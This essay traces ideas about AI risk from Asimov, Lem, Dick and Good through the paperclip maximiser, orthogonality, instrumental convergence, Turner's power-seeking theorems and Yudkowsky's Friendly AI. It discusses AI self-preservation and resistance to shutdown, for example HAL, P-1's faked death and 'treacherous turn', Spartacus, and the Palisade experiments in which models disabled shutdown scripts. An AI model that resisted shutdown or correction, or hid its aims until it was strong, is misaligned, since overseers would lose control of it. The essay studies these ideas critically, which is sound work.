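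The two readings are compatible, because Asimov could believe that robots needed built-in safeguards and still enjoy finding holes in his own. But as an engineering proposal, the Laws are very incomplete. They lack a definition of harm, a standard for how certain a robot must be before it acts, and a method for building any of this into a machine. In most of the stories, human experts such as Susan Calvin have to find out what has gone wrong and fix it, so if the Laws are reasonably safe in Asimov's world, it is partly because of these experts.

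In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, William Stoddard reads Williamson's "With Folded Hands" as an answer to Asimov. He wrote the appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave the story an award in 2018. Campbell had helped to formulate the Three Laws, and by 1947 readers of his magazine were used to benevolent robots. Stoddard points out that Williamson looked at Asimov's kind of robot from a different angle instead of going back to hostile ones. He left out the engineers who debug the rules and let the robots carry on with their work.

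## Machines that use everything for one pointless aim

The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" and the computer Colossus had aims that involved people. Other writers described machines whose aims had little to do with anybody's welfare, and which used up ores, cities or human bodies to make something nobody wanted. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that turns all available matter into paperclips. It depends on the claims that a very capable machine can have a worthless aim, and that almost any aim gives a machine reasons to gather resources and keep itself switched on. Most of the earlier texts deal with one of these claims much better than the other.

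### Citizens turned into discs

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem came close to the paperclip maximiser in a comic story about the space traveller Ijon Tichy. The usual reference is Lem (1954), *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy*, which takes its date from the collection *Sezam*, but a Polish weekly had printed the story on 27 December 1953.

Tichy lands on a planet covered with shining discs, each no more than half a metre across, whose rows form geometrical figures. The cities are undamaged and empty. One of the few survivors tells him that an inventor had built machines that could run factories without workers. The owners kept the profits, the workers starved, and goods that nobody could afford piled up in the warehouses. The ruling council would not make the owners share, so it asked the inventor for a machine that could govern.

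The council first rules that the Machine may not order or forbid anything, and may only change people's circumstances and offer them choices. The inventor replies that these rules cover how the Machine should act, and asks what its purpose is. In the Spanish translation, Lem's *Diarios de las estrellas* (1979), the council wants "Perfect and Absolute Order", and one member adds that the Machine's work should please people of refined taste. Some plot summaries give the answer as harmony instead.

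The Machine first sends out small black robots to buy up the unsold goods, which delights the owners. It then collects marble, gold and rock crystal, builds a dazzling palace and invites everyone in. Crowds enter for fifteen days and nobody comes out. The council demands an explanation from the inventor, but he was among the first to go in and is now a disc, which his son rolls in when he arrives in his father's place.

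The council orders the Machine to stop, and it pauses to answer. It complains that people have limbs sticking out everywhere, come in different sizes, and halt pointlessly to look at flowers and clouds. It says it has turned them into solid, durable shapes, arranged these in symmetrical patterns, and kept to the rules, since everybody entered by choice. A priest asks it to wait seventy years, but it refuses because it has already planned what to do with the planet once the last citizen has become a disc.

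The rule against force therefore achieves little. The Machine can't push anyone through the door, but it decides which choices people get. When the remaining nobles stay away, it announces that anyone may have a neighbour or relative taken to the palace. Each noble fears that someone else will act first, and by morning nearly all are gone. A designer who restricts a machine's methods but not its aim has to foresee every permitted method that would do as much harm as the forbidden ones.

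Lem's story has nearly every element of the paperclip story. His Machine gathers materials, turns people into products and then no longer needs them. But it seeks human bodies in particular, because untidy people are the disorder it must remove. A paperclip maximiser would use people only because their atoms were available. Lem's Machine also does not defend itself, although it won't give up its task, and nobody in the story tries to disconnect it.

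Lem's main target was political. Wołk (2017), in *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema*, compares the Tichy stories to the philosophical tales of the Enlightenment, which used strange countries to make readers reconsider their own. The survivor insists that the Machine respected everybody's freedom, and Tichy can't persuade him that a freedom to starve is worth little. Poland's communist censors approved the 1954 collection as a satire on capitalism, and apparently overlooked how much the story's state, obsessed with perfect order, resembled their own. On the four-level scale, the story has an image and a detailed mechanism. It comes nearest to an argument when the son says that his father had followed the council's instructions exactly, and that neither he nor the council knew what the Machine would do once it was running.

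### Factories that outlive their purpose

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories go on supplying the survivors of a nuclear war with food and goods. The survivors want to run their own affairs, and the factories will hand over control once people can produce enough for themselves. But the factories are using up the raw materials people would need to do that. If a district yields 100 tonnes of metal a year, the factory takes 90, and a human workshop would need 60 to match it, people can never meet the condition for taking over.

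The survivors get its attention by complaining that the milk is "pizzled", a made-up word, and the factory sends a machine to ask what they mean. It has no category for "we don't want any more". The survivors then pile up scarce tungsten where two factories' territories meet, and the factories go to war over it. At the end, a wrecked factory is still working deep underground. It fires out metal seeds that begin to assemble miniature factories wherever they land, and one survivor imagines them spreading beyond the Earth.

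Unlike the paperclip maximiser, Dick's factories start with a useful aim, which becomes pointless as the goods pile up, much as in Wiener's bottle factory. The story is a much closer match on resources. The factories fight because both need tungsten, not because they hate each other or the survivors, and neither gives any weight to what the fight destroys. Dick does not argue that other machines would behave this way, but a reader can easily see that the quarrel would be the same whatever the factories made.

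### A world with nobody to enjoy it

I. J. Good returned to ultraintelligent machines in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), five years after his paper on the intelligence explosion. He divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which did not exist yet, and expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He thought the dangers were serious enough that somebody should start an association to deal with them.

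In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good imagines that machines take over and humanity dies out. The society of machines would continue in "a complex and interesting manner", but it would apparently be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest. If machines can't be conscious, it would be a zombie world. George Eliot's narrator had pictured something similar in 1879. Good gives a zombie world a utility of zero and thinks many human societies have been worse, because most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 95 people in a hundred each have a utility of −1 and the other five each have +10, the total is −45, which is worse than the zombie world's zero.

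That sum compares the zombie world only with bad human societies. A society in which 95 people had lives worth +1 would score well above zero, and losing it would be a real loss. Good doesn't make that comparison in the passage.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the passage as an early case of pointless optimisation, but this seems to read a later idea into it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom needed the idea of a worthless *aim*, and Good's machines have no particular aim. They might be doing physics, composing fugues or building cathedrals, and their world would still be pointless because nobody would experience it. A paperclip maximiser's world would be monotonous even if the machine were conscious.

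### A theorem and a paperclip

In one story, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the story, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The Alignment Forum is a discussion site for AI safety researchers. People usually credit the example to Marvin Minsky, although the entry says only that it "possibly" comes from him.

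The example is clever because the aim looks harmless. A proof is a string of symbols, and no one's life depends on what it contains, but searching for it takes matter and energy. Suppose that each thousand computers halves the remaining chance of failure. One thousand computers then have a 50 per cent chance of finding the proof, two thousand have a 75 per cent chance, and ten thousand have a 99.9 per cent chance. The gains become tiny but never reach zero, so a machine with no other aim always has a reason to build another thousand.

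With the same numbers, a small penalty would be enough to stop the machine. If each thousand computers reduced its utility by the equivalent of 5 percentage points, it would build the fourth thousand, which adds 6.25 points, but not the fifth, which adds about 3. The catastrophe therefore requires a score that leaves out the harm to everyone else or gives it far too little weight. A penalty for ordering computers is fairly easy to write, but the designer would also need one for every other side effect, as with the chess robot.

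The danger may not end when the AI finds the proof, because a machine that is 99.9999 per cent sure of its proof could still use more hardware to check it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes this point about a machine that has to produce exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep building better ways to count. The argument applies only if the machine places no value on stopping. An ordinary program that halts after printing an answer does not have this problem, because nobody designed it to maximise its certainty.

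People who ask for a proof usually want to read it, teach it or use it. A machine that pursued the theorem for those reasons would have good reason to keep mathematicians alive, but the machine in the example has been given only the request.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) goes further and describes a machine with a worthless aim, making paperclips. Bostrom first uses the example to make a point about motives. He thinks it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist every attempt to change that aim. He later uses the example to describe an accident, in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it turns the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

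LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* explains why the example uses paperclips. They carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, and nobody is likely to build a superintelligence to make them, so the reader can consider the reasoning without taking sides about the aim. The machine has a reason to make itself more intelligent, because it would then make more paperclips. But the scenario doesn't strictly need an intelligence explosion. If a society has already handed most of its work to machines, a system of fairly modest general ability might take over the rest with some narrow trick.

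The obvious objection is that only an idiot would give such an order, and a paperclip company would want profit anyway. There are two quite different answers. Many readers take the moral to be that people must word their orders carefully, and for them paperclips simply stand in for some more plausible order with the same gap. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he intended another lesson. In his version people give the AI some sensible goal, but the processes inside it settle on a different one, which looks completely arbitrary from outside. The "squiggles" in the new name are tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy it. (Who first wrote about paperclips is a separate and surprisingly awkward question.)

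Yudkowsky's reading answers the objection, since no one has to ask for squiggles. But it assumes that training or self-modification tends to produce arbitrary goals, which the thought experiment doesn't establish. Bostrom's 2003 wording fits either reading, because a big mistake in designing a goal system could be in how the goal is worded or in the machinery meant to implement it.

### Could something so clever want something so stupid?

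A paperclip maximiser that dismantles planets to make paperclips isn't making a mistake by its own standards, because its goal doesn't include love, variety or life itself. According to LessWrong, the same behaviour would be super-stupidity in a human, because it would sacrifice all three, which humans want. Many people find the maximiser absurd because they think a machine clever enough to dismantle planets must also be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it.

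Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis generalises this reply. It holds that "more or less" any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. He includes the qualification partly because a very simple mind could not hold a goal that only a complicated mind can represent.

He gives several arguments for the thesis, so that a reader who rejects one can accept another. The best known draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A person who believes that the bus leaves at six will run for it only if she also wants to catch it. More intelligence gives an agent better beliefs and plans, but if Hume is right, these alone never produce a new basic desire. A reader who thinks Hume was wrong about humans can still accept that engineers could build a machine that works this way.

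Some philosophers think that ends, as well as means, can be irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight headache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational in itself, however skilfully the man acted on it. Someone who agrees might also think a preference for paperclips irrational.

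Bostrom can accept this, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning. A machine with this skill and a preference for paperclips may be irrational in Parfit's sense, but it will be just as good at making them. The critic would have to show that a machine *cannot* become extremely good at planning without also coming to care about what is worth wanting. Some clever people pursue very odd projects, which is weak evidence against that claim.

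Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a sharper objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?* They argue that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Machines are expected to overtake us in *general* intelligence, the sort people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which is only the ability to reach given goals. If the superintelligence has general intelligence, it can question whether it should be making paperclips.

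The best answer, and probably the one most defenders would give, is that the machine could ask this question without changing its mind. It would have to judge the answer by some standard, and the standard it has is paperclips. Whether a reflective mind can avoid acquiring other standards is an open question, and Müller and Cannon are right that a definition can't settle it.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so a critic can also accept it and still expect most AIs to have decent goals. According to LessWrong, human values seem unlikely to emerge by themselves from a generic optimisation process. That is reasonable for a process with no human input. But companies train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers, so the models at least start with a great deal of information about what people value. Whether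 they come to share those values depends on their training, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover.

### The power switch

A machine with a silly aim would do serious harm only if nobody could turn it off. Good explained in his 1970 paper why turning a machine off might fail, in another passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. In his scenario, the machine begins by advising that its operators should be well-paid older men who won't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

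The early steps are the most convincing because they require no force and each is a sensible staffing decision. An organisation that has profited from the machine's advice for years will probably follow it on salaries too. Good concludes that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

In this passage he explains how a machine could keep itself switched on, but not why it would want to. A machine wouldn't have a politician's human reasons for wanting to stay in office, but fiction of the late 1960s and the 1970s offers several others.

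In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in an antenna unit, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. They go into a pod where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It then kills one of them, turns off the life support of three others in hibernation, and refuses to let the last, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. HAL tells him that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

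This reason is instrumental, and Omohundro later gave his chess robot much the same one. But the film also gives HAL a different reason, because HAL says it is afraid as Bowman removes its memory. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year adds that HAL had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two waking astronauts, which conflicted with its commitment to the truth. In the novel, HAL had also never slept, so it believed that being disconnected meant death.

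If another computer could do the job equally well, a machine that cared only about the mission would hand over to it, but a frightened one would not. The astronauts do plan to continue under the control of a computer on Earth. HAL might still think itself the better pilot, though, so the plot doesn't quite show which of the two motives it has.

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into computers over telephone lines, copy itself to them and learn from failed attempts. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the program later works out how to make itself more intelligent, seeks resources and its own survival, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Bostrom calls this last kind of behaviour a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win.

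Suppose a machine planning such a turn would win an open fight one time in ten today, but nine times in ten after a year of quiet growth. If it can wait unnoticed, it should, and observers can learn nothing about its aims from its good behaviour during that year. Ryan's program does not work all of this out for itself, because its original task was to spread and its author had added features to keep it hidden.

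James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) opens with an accident on the Moon. A computer network asked to clear a ridge quickly bombards it with material from an electromagnetic launcher while a survey team is nearby. This meets the request, but the network has no information about why people would prefer excavators. Scientists wonder whether a more capable system would be safer or more dangerous, and an experiment tests whether people could still shut it down.

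They test it on a space station by giving a learning system called Spartacus an instinct for survival and then cutting off its power. Spartacus finds other power supplies, learns to protect them and eventually fights the people on board with machines it has designed. The war ends when it realises that the humans are beings who also want to survive.

Hogan's scientists were right to test the switch somewhere remote before relying on it. But because they installed the wish to survive, their experiment can't show whether a machine would develop one unprompted. The Alignment Forum uses the novel as its example of "emergent pressures", a phrase that fits the machine's defences, which nobody designed, better than its survival instinct. The peaceful ending also depends on Spartacus caring about other minds once it recognises them, but under the orthogonality thesis a machine could recognise other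 minds and still not care about them.

### From a pattern to a theorem

Omohundro supplied the missing motive in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His robot protects itself and gathers money because both help it win at chess. P-1's programmer and Hogan's scientists had to build in a wish to survive, but Omohundro's robot needs only an aim, some foresight and the power to act on it. He also lists a drive to avoid "counterfeit utility". A robot that counts its wins in a register could raise the count by editing the register. Omohundro argues that it would protect itself against this, because its present aim is to win games and editing the register wins none.

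Bostrom stated the general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list has five:

- staying in existence,
- keeping one's present final goals,
- becoming more intelligent,
- improving one's technology,
- acquiring resources.

"Wide range" allows for exceptions. An agent that can leave a trustworthy successor with the same goal may not mind being destroyed, and a HAL devoted only to its mission might not either. An agent whose goal is to be switched off by noon has no reason to keep itself running longer. Bostrom also warns that the thesis helps to predict the means an agent would want, but not whether it will obtain them.

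Both versions have a weakness in the phrase "almost any goal". Omohundro and Bostrom support it with examples, and a sceptic can ask whether they chose goals that suit their argument. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues stated the claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They asked what the best plan would be for *every* way of distributing rewards over the situations a machine could reach.

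In a small example decision tree, a machine can accept shutdown or stay on. If it stays on, it can work with a small budget, which leads to outcome A, or obtain a large budget, which lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D. Counting "off", there are five final outcomes. Assigning five different scores to them in every possible order gives 120 goals. For each goal, the best plan is the path to the outcome with the highest score.

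| Choice | Outcomes it can lead to | Goals for which it is best | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Off | 24 of 120 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Stay on, small budget | A | 24 of 120 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Stay on, large budget | B, C, D | 72 of 120 (60%) | 0.75 |

Staying on is best for 96 of the 120 goals, or 80 per cent, and a large budget is best for 60 per cent, although none of the goals includes survival or money. The last column gives the average of the best score within reach when scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define power in roughly this way, as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. Their theorems extend the counting to much larger problems with suitable symmetries, in which one choice leaves the machine all the options that another does, and more.

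The result depends on how outcomes are counted, and critics have focused on this. If the modeller distinguishes ten ways of being off, according to whether the lights are on, who has the key and so forth, there are fourteen outcomes, and shutdown is best for 10 in 14 goals, or 71 per cent. The reply is that a running machine can usually change the world in far more ways than a switched-off one, so a fair count should still favour staying on. That seems right for a machine with many options, but it is a judgement about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem.

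A second difficulty is that engineers don't choose rewards at random. If they reward the machine for shutting down on request, and it learns the goal they intended, the other 96 goals are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues' result still shows that a machine can act as if it wanted to survive without anyone building in that wish, but it doesn't give the probability that a real project will produce such a machine. The theorem about shutdown also assumes a machine that plans perfectly and gives rewards in the distant future nearly as much weight as immediate ones. A program that counts only the reward for its next answer gains nothing from being on tomorrow. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of perfect planning and found similar tendencies in many other kinds of decision-making, provided that changing the machine's goal can easily redirect its behaviour.

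In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis. He finds that even a rational agent with randomly chosen desires leans towards keeping those desires, towards options that leave less to chance, and towards options that allow more choices later. He finds no general lean towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the thesis at best weakly supports expecting a catastrophe. Readers who think money and computing power nearly always bring more choices will find this less reassuring than he does.

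The table compares the texts. "Built in" means that the people who made the machine gave it the tendency directly.

| Text | Pointless aim | Gathers resources | Protects itself | General argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lem, Tichy's voyage (1953–54) | Yes, patterns of discs | Yes | Only refuses to stop | Hardly any |
| Dick, "Autofac" (1955) | Becomes pointless | Yes, by war | Yes, through copies | No |
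| *2001* (1968) | No | No | Yes, for the mission and from fear | No |
| Good (1970) | No, but nobody is there to care | Takes control | Yes | For the means, not the motive |
| Ryan, *P-1* (1977) | No clear aim | Yes, partly built in | Yes, partly built in | No |
| Hogan, *Two Faces* (1979) | No | Yes, to survive | Yes, built in | A test instead |
| Riemann example | A small aim at a vast cost | Yes | Not in the short version | Implied |
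| Bostrom (2003) | Yes, paperclips | Yes | Yes, protects its aim | Yes |
| Omohundro (2008) | Trivial, chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom (2012) | Any aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues (2021) | Any aim | Yes | Yes | Yes, with proofs |

Lem wrote about a machine with a clearly pointless aim, and Kubrick and Clarke wrote about one that defends itself because of its aim, but none of the stories combines the two. Once Bostrom did, the machine's aim could be as silly as he liked, because the danger came from what the machine would do to achieve it.

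### What present systems do about the switch

Researchers can now try Hogan's experiment on a small scale. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple problems on a computer and warned them that it would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Some did so even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown.

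The researchers had not asked for self-protection, so the result looks like a small example of instrumental convergence. But the models had also been told to finish the problems, and they may have put the wrong instruction first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the resistance they studied disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In the Palisade experiments, clearer wording generally reduced the behaviour but did not always remove it.

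Omohundro's argument depends on whether a system models its own shutdown as an obstacle and acts on that, not on whether it values its own existence. His robot doesn't value its existence, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its sums hasn't shown that it does either. In tests, some systems evidently do treat shutdown as an obstacle and act on that, over tasks lasting minutes. The experiments don't establish whether they would do so for an aim of their own, over months, and against people trying to stop them.

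## From "serve mankind" to a design called Friendly AI

I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion and a remedy for its dangers in the same paragraph. In a 1959 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he wrote that machines designing better machines could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity. He thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

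### An aim without a method

Twelve years earlier, Jack Williamson had given his humanoids almost the same aim, and they made prisoners of the people they served. Good's sentence doesn't rule this out, because serving people could mean doing what they ask, what is good for them, or what they would ask if they knew as much as the machine did, and these often conflict. Good also didn't explain how an engineer would give a machine any such aim. He expected only a short gap between having no very good machines and having a great many, and he hoped that experiments on ordinary computers would lengthen it and give people time to adapt.

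In 1982 Good noted that philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years without solving it. He suggested that one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first "and then ask it to solve philosophical problems". This makes some sense, because a machine that far surpassed all human intellectual activity would also be better than us at philosophy. But a machine built to maximise paperclips might work out the right answer and still give a different one that leads to more paperclips. Good's plan works only if the machine is already honest and willing to wait for instructions, yet how a machine should behave is a large part of what he hoped to learn from it. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily be better than people at moral thinking, but that its designers would still have to choose its original motivations.

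Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), have machines that are good by design. Immensely intelligent Minds run the ships and habitats of a rich civilisation. They have at least as much power as Williamson's humanoids, but they let people risk their lives for fun. Banks hints at why. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI built without any bias from its makers promptly leaves the material universe, so a useful Mind must inherit something of the culture that built it. Minds also watch each other. In *Excession* (1996), they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, although some of them secretly help to provoke a war. Banks doesn't explain how the first Mind got its decent values, when there were no others to watch it.

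In Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay* (1996), a golem called Dorfl obeys the words in its head until somebody tells it that it owns itself. It then replaces "Thou Shalt Not" with "I Will Not" and goes on behaving well. Yudkowsky quoted the scene at length in *Creating Friendly AI* because he wanted an AI's goodness to come from what it wants, as Dorfl's does. But Pratchett removed Dorfl's orders without saying where its remaining decency came from, and a real machine that lost all its instructions would have none.

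### From a mailing list to a design

The phrase "friendly AI" was in use by 25 October 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) posted a reply to a futurist mailing list under a subject line that already contained it. The writer Damien Broderick had guessed that most AI researchers would find such work premature, like fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windscreen for breaking the sound barrier. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a buggy that improves itself. In the same thread, he said he had been discussing Friendly AI with the researcher Ben Goertzel on another list. Goertzel pictured an AI that would grow slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the growth would be fast, or at least that designers should prepare for fast growth.

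The term is probably at least a little older. When a first version of the long text went out for comment on 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, reminded readers that he had taken time off the previous September to write "a small subpaper" with that name. By April, the subpaper had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper it belonged to.

In a message of 6 November 2000, Yudkowsky admitted that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. If moral facts exist, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and act on them, nobody needs to design its goals. Yudkowsky stopped assuming that morality was objective, but he did not rule it out. *Creating Friendly AI* says a Friendly AI should be able to cope whether or not objective morality exists.

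### Building a nature

Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that, once it can make real plans, benefits people and does not harm them. He divided the design problem into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (being able to learn what is Friendly) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because the other two resemble the ordinary AI problems of acquiring and correcting skills and beliefs. Structure and acquisition together would let an AI recover from its programmers' mistakes about content.

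Fixed laws such as Asimov's consist only of content. Yudkowsky thought a list of prohibitions worse than useless without the other two parts, both because somebody might forget an item and because a safeguard that depends on the AI being dim or misinformed will fail as the AI improves. He compared the job to building a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A designer of Friendly AI should likewise plan for a machine that nobody can restrain by force, even if a weaker one seems more likely.

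Prohibitions also come too late, because they matter only when the AI already wants to do the forbidden thing. By then, Yudkowsky wrote, "you've already lost". In *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction from 2001, he contrasts fiction, where the problem is how people can deal with a machine whose nature is given, with Friendly AI, where the problem is how to build that nature. He compares adding endless coercions to a machine that has no wish to resist with charging a door you believe is locked and finding it ajar.

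Yudkowsky was equally against relying on human motives. A machine without our evolutionary history has no selfishness or resentment for a designer to suppress, but it has no kindness either. He did not propose to copy the human instinct for friendship. His model for a stable goal was Gandhi, who could have chosen evil but didn't, because it would have hurt people.

Yudkowsky provisionally proposed "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI should avoid causing pain, death or alteration that somebody doesn't want, and should try to fulfil people's requests. He imagined that a superintelligence with this aim might become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, under which killing anyone without permission would be physically impossible. Like a guardian machine, the Sysop would protect lives, but it would also protect choices, so a person could still go for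 a dangerous drive.

The hard cases are about consent. Yudkowsky quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about software citizens whom nobody may alter without permission. A citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years because the mind is too damaged to authorise help. In a margin note, Yudkowsky asks why the citizen did not authorise it in advance. Doing so is sensible, but someone must still judge when the authorisation applies, perhaps while the citizen loudly objects. Sledge was in much the same position when the humanoids treated his objections as an illness and cured him of them.

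### A goal that might be wrong

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting them, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist being changed to value checkers. Yudkowsky's solution, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the AI aim at whatever "Friendliness" really is and treat the description in its memory as a best guess. Similarly, someone who wants to reach a shop before it closes, and believes it closes at six, is glad to hear that it closes at five today.

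Yudkowsky worked out how such an AI would take a correction. Suppose that it thinks an action is 90 per cent likely to be Friendly. It also has estimates of how often the programmers would praise, condemn or ignore a good action and a bad one. In 100,000 imagined cases, the numbers come out like this:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
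| Action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A single objection from a programmer lowers the AI's confidence that something is good from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the programmers say nothing, its confidence rises slightly, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad.

The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to stay in touch with its programmers. If a plan is 90 per cent likely to fit the current description of Friendliness, and the description is 90 per cent likely to be right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Usually the doubt about the description affects every plan equally and doesn't change the choice, but it counts against a plan that would cut the AI off from its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right meaning of Friendliness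 if it asks them and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't.

The outcome depends on what the hypothesis is about. An AI that is trying to get programmers to type approval will do better by controlling the keyboard than by being Friendly. Yudkowsky saw this danger and warned that merely attaching probabilities to goals would produce "only the temporary illusion of flexibility". He described how the AI should distinguish a goal from the evidence for it, but gave no method that somebody could program and check.

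### When the programmers are wrong

Yudkowsky illustrates the remaining problems with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and won't change its mind because that would mean fewer copies. In a second version, it wants him to be satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain. In a third, it understands that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane programmer wants and accepts the correction at once, but it has already converted the American Midwest by then.

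The AI in the fourth version pauses to ask. It still thinks that making copies is probably right, but it has been wrong before, and a ten-second delay would do much less harm than losing the Midwest. It has learned some general cautions, which Yudkowsky called ethical injunctions, and has practised in "wisdom tournaments", where it simulates how it would have behaved if it had been slower, biased or misinformed, and looks for habits that would still have kept it out of trouble.

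His most ambitious proposal was that the AI should correct errors in its own design. If a programmer trying to type "friendly" accidentally types "frqendly", anyone who knows what she was trying to do will correct the typo. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to see its own code in the same way, as the result of a chain of causes that starts with human intentions, and to repair whatever got into the chain by accident. If the programmers later realised that the entire approach in *Creating Friendly AI* was a mistake, the AI should be able to rebuild itself using a better one.

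A bad moral belief is harder to recognise as an error than a typing mistake, because the programmer may have intended it. Yudkowsky's AI would therefore also study how people form their beliefs, and give less weight to those that arise from prejudice or bad reasoning. When asked who he was to decide what Friendliness is, he answered "Absolutely nobody!" He hoped that the standards people use to judge moral beliefs have enough in common for different teams of programmers to build much the same AI.

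Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is circular. The AI trusts its programmers partly because they have told it that they are trustworthy. If it concludes independently that there is a 0.2 per cent chance that they have overstated everything, no further assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may come to doubt nearly everything they have taught it. Yudkowsky's advice not to lie to the AI is good, but it doesn't help an AI that has correctly noticed that its makers are biased and must use the habits of thought they gave it to work out how they are biased.

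On the four-level scale, *Creating Friendly AI* goes well beyond Good's one sentence. It contains mechanisms, arguments for them and occasional worked calculations, but no formal model of the whole design.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a more definite answer to the question of what a Friendly AI should aim at, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. One of his examples is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey his words, but he would have asked for box B if he had known. The proposal applies this idea to the whole of humanity:

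1. The AI models what people believe and want, and how their wishes would change.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It looks for wishes that agree with each other after this change and that it can predict with some confidence. Blocking a result should be easier than creating one.
4. It acts on what is left, which may include replacing this procedure with another.

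A programmer following this plan does not have to write down the right values, or even know them. In that respect the plan resembles Good's idea of asking the machine, except that the machine answers a question about people rather than about ethics in the abstract. It also allows for Minsky's point that people don't know what they want.

But there may be no single fact about what Fred would want. His view may depend on whether he reads the case for eating meat before or after the case against it. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised a related difficulty for theories that define a person's good by what she would want with full information. Some ways of life can be experienced only by people who don't know others. A woman who vividly remembers life in a large city can't also know what it is like to be content in a village without ever having seen a city, so it is unclear who could compare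 the two from experience.

People's improved wishes might also conflict. Suppose a third of humanity would rank three futures A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The AI could decline to act, but doing nothing may amount to choosing one of the three. Agreement on something that shocks us now would be more awkward still, because we could not easily tell whether people had learned something or the extrapolation had gone wrong. Yudkowsky considered letting a person review the outcome and veto it, but a veto would be of little use if it merely protected present prejudices.

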